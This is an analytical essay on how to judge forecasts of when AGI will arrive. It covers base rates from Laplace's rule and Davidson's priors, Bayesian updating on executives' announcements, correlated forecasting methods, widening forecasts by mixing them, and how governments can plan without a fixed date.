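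It is also unclear how to apply Todd's correction to a longer forecast. Suppose a chief executive expects AGI in three years. If leaders' predictions run up to a year late, however far ahead they look, AGI should arrive in three to four years. If events can take up to three times as long as leaders predict, it could take nine. Under both rules, something predicted in six months could take up to 18, so six-month forecasts can't be used to tell which rule is right.

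### Why good benchmark forecasts do not settle the AGI date

Epoch AI found little relationship between how accurately AI Digest's respondents forecast next year's benchmarks and when they expected HLMI. If such accuracy were a sign of good judgment about AGI, the best forecasters would tend to agree on the date. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 on the five benchmark questions, and those who expected it later had 0.059, where higher is better. This gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. A gap at least as large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally skilled.

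This was a fairly weak test. It covered five related benchmarks over one year, and hardly anyone in the sample expected HLMI after 2040, so it cannot show how accurate people with very late dates would have been. Similarly, in the Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

There is a good reason to expect little connection. In the simplest case, a forecaster who measures AI ability on some scale gets a waiting time from

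$$\text{years to AGI} = \frac{\text{level AGI requires} - \text{level today}}{\text{progress per year}}.$$

Benchmark results test only a forecaster's predicted rate of progress. Suppose two people both correctly predict ten points of progress a year, but one thinks AGI needs another 30 points and the other thinks it needs 200. Their AGI dates are 3 and 20 years away, and their equal accuracy gives no reason to prefer either date.

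Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much progress toward HLMI they infer from rising benchmark scores. Erdil infers less, so he can reasonably keep his date even as AI masters one test after another.

Short-range results are still relevant to some late dates. A LEAP panelist who put AGI in 2050 because they expected eight-hour tasks only in 2030 now has a reason to bring the date forward, while one who chose 2050 because they doubt that METR's tasks resemble real jobs has much less reason. Published medians don't show which kind of panelist is more common, though the written explanations that LEAP collects with its forecasts might.

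The date of AGI also depends on things that these forecasters have predicted less well than test scores. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for the years to 2026 and found that most of its technical claims had held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones had not. Skill at extrapolating technical trends gives a forecaster no special advantage in predicting whether a government will stop them, and Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more from now on, as governments and voters respond to AI.

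The next large batch of Persuasion Tournament questions comes due in 2030. It will test forecasts made eight years ahead, which is much closer to the task of dating AGI, but several of the AGI dates it could help people judge will have passed by then.

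## How far the record should discount a specific date

Anyone making a decision before 2030 has to judge today's AGI dates by the record so far, in which every predicted date that has passed was wrong. Many people conclude that today's dates are probably wrong too. One reason given in the forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* is that some well-known people who now predict AGI soon have made similar predictions before and were wrong. In 2016, Muehlhauser described a broader version of the argument, which is that people have repeatedly overhyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well.

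### What a missed date shows

Forecasts that AGI would arrive by 2026 will have failed whether it arrives in 2027 or in 2126. Their failure has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the failures alone give no reason to prefer the later date.

A search for lost keys has a similar structure. Suppose someone knows that the keys are in one of ten drawers and has found seven of them empty. The chance that the next drawer holds the keys has risen from one in ten to one in three. If the person was only 50% sure at the start that the keys were in any of the drawers, seven empty drawers should lower that to 23%, but the chance for the next drawer still rises, from 5% to almost 8%. With AGI, nobody knows how many drawers there are, which makes each failure more discouraging, by an amount that depends on what people believed at the start.

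A missed date is evidence against the method behind it. Suppose a method gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2000. If the method was sound, the chance of a miss was 20%. If the method was worthless and the true chance of AGI by 2000 was 10%, the chance of a miss was 90%. The miss was therefore 4.5 times as likely if the method was worthless, which should lower confidence in any new forecast that uses the same method.

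Today's forecasters can measure how fast training compute and task lengths are growing, but like earlier forecasters, they still rely largely on judgment to decide how much of either AGI requires. The record counts most heavily against that judgment and hardly at all against a forecast of next year's task lengths. If a forecaster misses a date and names a new one without changing anything else, as Musk seems to have done, the new date deserves the full discount.

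There are also fewer separate failures than missed dates. Many of the founders believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligence, and their dates failed together when that belief proved wrong, so ten such misses are closer to one failed test than to ten.

Any discount also depends on which past forecasts people consult. The AGI dates that have come due were all too early, but most of the forecasts of AI abilities and revenue that researchers have scored since 2022 were too slow. Armstrong and colleagues observe that people who predict from a group of similar cases rarely justify the grouping beyond its general plausibility. Readers can cite the first set of forecasts if they expect today's dates to slip, or the second if they expect AGI even sooner. Neither set justifies simply adding years to a forecast or subtracting them.

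The record gives a clearer reason to distrust narrow ranges. In 1959, Good set his range by multiplying and dividing his estimate of 20 years by 1.5, but he needed a factor of more than three. If a forecaster today expects AGI in five years, Good's factor gives a range from early 2030 to mid-2034, while a factor of three gives a range from the second half of 2028 to the end of 2041. Good's error alone is a crude guide to the right factor. AI Digest's respondents showed that people can set good ranges one year ahead, but nobody has shown the same skill over decades.

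### A base rate from seventy years of trying

The years without AGI are evidence in their own right, whether or not anyone made predictions about them. The French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for evidence of this kind. He asked how sure people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the fraction of successes. If researchers have tried for $n$ years without success, the chance of success is

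$$\frac{1}{n+2} \text{ in the next year} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m}{n+m+1} \text{ within } m \text{ years.}$$

AI research has been going for 70 years, counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. The rule gives AGI a 1 in 72 (1.4%) chance of arriving in the next year and a 10 in 81 (12%) chance of arriving in the next ten. The median is 71 years away, in 2097, because under this rule the median wait is always about as long as the time people have already spent trying.

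In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) identified serious faults in this calculation. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten, a more optimistic forecast than even Simon's. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

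Davidson kept the basic model, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* describes as a sequence of yearly trials with the same unknown chance of success. But he let the forecaster choose the probability for the first trial, by considering how often other ambitious research projects succeed quickly. If that probability is $1/N$, and the imaginary record still contains one success, the chance of AGI within the next $m$ years is

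$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $N$ is 2. Davidson favored values of $N$ between 100 and 1,000 and thought values below 50 or above 3,000 would be hard to defend. The table applies the formula to 1956 and to the present.

| Chance in the first year | First ten years, seen from 1956 | Next year, after 70 failures | Next ten years, after 70 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
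| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Seventy years without AGI sharply reduce the estimate of someone who started with Laplace's 50%, but they lower the ten-year chance only from 3.2% to 2.6% for someone who started at 1 in 300. Davidson likewise concluded from his own figures that the failure so far is not strong evidence that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. A very low estimate has to come mainly from a belief that AGI would have seemed centuries away even in 1956.

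Far more people work on AI today than in 1960, with far better computers, so calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count. Davidson repeated the calculation, treating each 1% increase in total research effort or in computation as a trial. Under his central assumptions, the chance of AGI between 2021 and the end of 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computation. He combined these, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%. Other assumptions he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

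One reader, commenting on *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, rejects the approach as useless because AI research had no clear-cut first trial and no one could sensibly assign a probability to one. Davidson had already replied to this type of objection. He also tried models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly chances were within a factor of two of his own. This suggests that the model's artificial trials do little harm. But choosing the first probability is still a matter of intuition, and that choice changes the answer more than anything else.

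The more serious limitation is that these figures ignore what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had been in isolation since 1956 and received only a yearly report on the amount of AI research and whether AGI existed yet. That person would give the same answer whether the best program could barely play checkers or had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were still so far from AGI. By late 2026 the same omission more likely makes them too low. A forecaster can reasonably start with this kind of base rate, but then has to account for what is known about present systems.

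### Updating on new evidence

Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that AGI is near, meaning within ten years, and then hears the head of an AI company announce that it is. If the executive would say this 90% of the time when AGI is near and 60% of the time when it is not, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.60} \approx 14\%.$$

If the executive would say it only 20% of the time when AGI is not near, the same calculation gives 33%. The difference comes entirely from how often the executive raises false alarms. The executive's confidence or access to secret models matters only if it changes that rate.

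Part of the false-alarm rate can be checked for people with a long public record. AGI did not arrive within ten years of any date before December 2016, so anyone who said in 2015 that it would was raising a false alarm. Most of today's company leaders have said much more about AGI since then than before, so this check covers only a few of them.

When someone often announces that AGI is near, their silence can be more informative than another announcement. The executive with the 60% false-alarm rate would stay silent 10% of the time if AGI were near and 40% of the time if it were not. Silence would therefore lower a listener's probability that AGI is near from 10% to under 3%, a proportionally larger change than the rise to 14% after an announcement.

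The achievements of AI systems can be stronger evidence than anyone's announcements. Someone might think that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 was four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. That person should raise their probability of AGI by 2036 from 10% to 31%. Others will choose a smaller ratio, perhaps because they think mathematics is unusually easy to automate, but they would then be disagreeing about a specific question.

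### Whether agreement between methods adds anything

Several announcements are stronger evidence for a date than one only to the extent that they are independent. If five executives each independently provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability of that date rises from 10% to 46%. If four of them are repeating the first, it should rise only to 14%.

Sarma and colleagues reason this way in their review for RAND. They report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and argue that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal". The shift is real. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's definition of AGI sets a lower bar than many others.

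It is much more doubtful that the methods are independent. Surveyed researchers became more optimistic after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and the RAND review notes that prediction markets also move quickly after major model releases. The models based on computing power use measurements of the same systems. Forecasters also read one another, since anyone trading on an AGI question can look up the latest survey, METR's chart and the AI Futures Project's dates before choosing a number.

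The review supports the apparent convergence by citing "an independent European policy assessment" that expected AGI plausibly between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. But the review also says that this assessment examined the same evidence, and RAND published it as well. The assessment shows that a second group of analysts found the evidence persuasive, but it adds almost no new information about AGI.

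Suppose a method's forecast would shift toward earlier dates 80% of the time if AGI were near, and 40% of the time if it were not. One shift then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Three independent shifts would have a combined ratio of 8, raising the probability that AGI is near from 10% to 47%. If the same news caused all three shifts, the ratio would stay at 2 and the probability would rise only to 18%.

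Averaging the dates themselves runs into the same problem. If the errors of $k$ forecasts have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, three methods are worth 1.15 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.25. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates before AGI arrives, but it would have to be quite low for agreement to be impressive.

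Sarma and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They also consider it circular to treat investment as separate confirmation, because the companies that spend the most on AI often publish the earliest dates. Financial evidence is also ambiguous, since *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that the stock market doesn't expect AGI within five years.

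Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation and became a target that chip companies planned around. If forecasts of early AGI attract money and researchers, those forecasts may become more accurate. But forecasters who agree because they are all watching that money would all be wrong if investors left.

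The agreement between methods is best treated as evidence that AI has improved faster than most people expected, which benchmark results show more directly. It is much weaker evidence for a specific date, and the methods disagree about the date. The RAND review puts forecasts from markets and computing models in the 2030s, while the 2023 survey had medians of 2047 and 2116 for its two milestones. The review's table of signals rates the robustness of the shift toward earlier dates as high and that of specific dates as low.

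A shift toward earlier forecasts last year is not a reason to expect another. A forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year already has a reason to name it now. Forecasters also revise their dates in both directions, as Kokotajlo did in 2025 and 2026.

### How to widen a forecast

A forecaster who accepts that narrow ranges have a bad record can widen a forecast by mixing it with a broader one. If the original forecast gives AGI a chance $F(t)$ of arriving by year $t$, and the broader one gives $B(t)$, the mixture is

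$$wF(t) + (1-w)B(t),$$

where $w$ is the weight on the original. The table mixes the forecasts of Ruth, who was confident that AGI would arrive in the 2030s, and Omar, who had the same median but was far less certain.

| AGI has arrived by the end of | Ruth | Omar | 80% Ruth, 20% Omar | 50% each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | under 1% | 20% | about 4% | about 10% |
| 2032 | 10% | 40% | 16% | 25% |
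| 2035 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 95% | 58% | 88% | 77% |
| 2060 | over 99% | 75% | about 95% | about 87% |

An equal mixture leaves the median at 2035 but makes both much earlier and much later dates more likely. The chance of AGI by the end of 2028 rises from under 1% to about 10%, and the chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2040 rises from 5% to almost a quarter. Ruth's overconfidence also made her dismiss the possibility of AGI within two years or so, although people who call a forecast overconfident often mean that its date is too early.

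Mixing guards against a large error at the risk of only a small one. The equal mixture gives every outcome at least half the probability that Ruth does, and it gives AGI by the end of 2028 more than ten times her probability.

A forecaster can weight the original forecast by their confidence in its assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues point out that exposing a hidden assumption usually increases uncertainty, because the model gives no information about futures in which the assumption is false. Suppose a forecast assumes that investment will keep growing and that task length is a good measure of progress toward AGI. A forecaster who is 80% sure of each, and thinks they are independent, should be 64% sure of both. The other 36% of the weight should go to a broader forecast.

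In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, three well-known experts who disagree. He argues that anyone with a narrow forecast must think that equally informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Ord defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to take over the world and double the pace of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

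Giving weight to other people's forecasts can have the same two-sided effect. One forecaster commenting on Ord's *Broad Timelines* reported that doing so made the median somewhat later but also raised the chance of very short timelines.

Ord's argument is persuasive against anyone who is nearly certain of a particular year, but expert disagreement does not permanently limit how narrow a forecast can be. The experts may rely on the same weak evidence, so their spread could be too narrow, or some of them may have stopped paying attention. New evidence should also move a wide forecast. Ord gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Someone who shares that estimate and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if AI is that close as if it is not should raise the estimate to 50%.

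### Planning without a date

Weak forecasts can still be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI arrives within ten years. It is worth buying at any probability above 5%, so the decision is the same whether the executive's announcement raised the probability to 14% or 33%. If the precaution would prevent only $4 billion of harm, the threshold rises to 25%, and the decision depends on how strong the announcement is as evidence.

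Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for several scenarios instead of choosing one date. They compare this to how militaries plan for a conflict over Taiwan without waiting for analysts to agree on how likely it is. In one of Kokotajlo's forecasts from early 2026, which *Broad Timelines* divides by American presidential term, AI that matches top experts has a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. By that forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong term.

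The RAND review separates measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives from measures whose value depends on the date. The first group includes hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking their abilities and setting up forums for international coordination. The second includes strict safety rules that take effect soon, which make more sense if AGI is close, and waiting to see how AI affects jobs, which makes more sense if it is far away. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumptions about timing openly and reconsider them as evidence arrives.

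They also recommend responding to different kinds of evidence in different areas. Security agencies should act when a dangerous ability first exists, since waiting until a company sells it could be too late. Labor policy can respond to actual changes in jobs and wages, but only if governments have already built the means to do so, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation and administration.

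Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Badly designed rules can favor large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions this prevents. Sarma and colleagues warn that "better safe than sorry", taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of spending. They prefer measures that are useful in every scenario, which avoids part of this problem, but such measures still compete with other government work for money and staff.

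A common objection to wide forecasts is that they give officials an excuse to do nothing. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord shares this concern. He thinks "we don't know" is the best short answer to when AGI will arrive, but worries that a minister who hears it will feel free to assume whichever date is most convenient. He compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, and should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the second is. In *Broad Timelines* he adds that waiting for a clearer forecast is also a mistake, because the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses are left.

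The opposite error is to abandon every slow project because AGI might come first. In the interview, Ord estimates that a five-year project could lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value for this reason. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one would still be worth five times as much after a 50% loss. But for someone who gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before the project pays off, the same project would be worth only half as much as the quick one.

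The objection about inaction applies more strongly to RAND's advice than to Ord's volcano. Sarma and colleagues propose concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against committing in advance to particular responses, because the right response will depend on circumstances, and they note that AI has already passed many striking milestones without any dramatic change in policy. If a trigger requires only another review, officials can carry out the review and still do nothing. If METR's trend continues, AI could meet the RAND trigger for multi-week software projects in the first half of 2027. Governments could reduce the risk of inaction by deciding before then who will conduct the review, how soon it must finish and which measures the reviewers must accept or reject.
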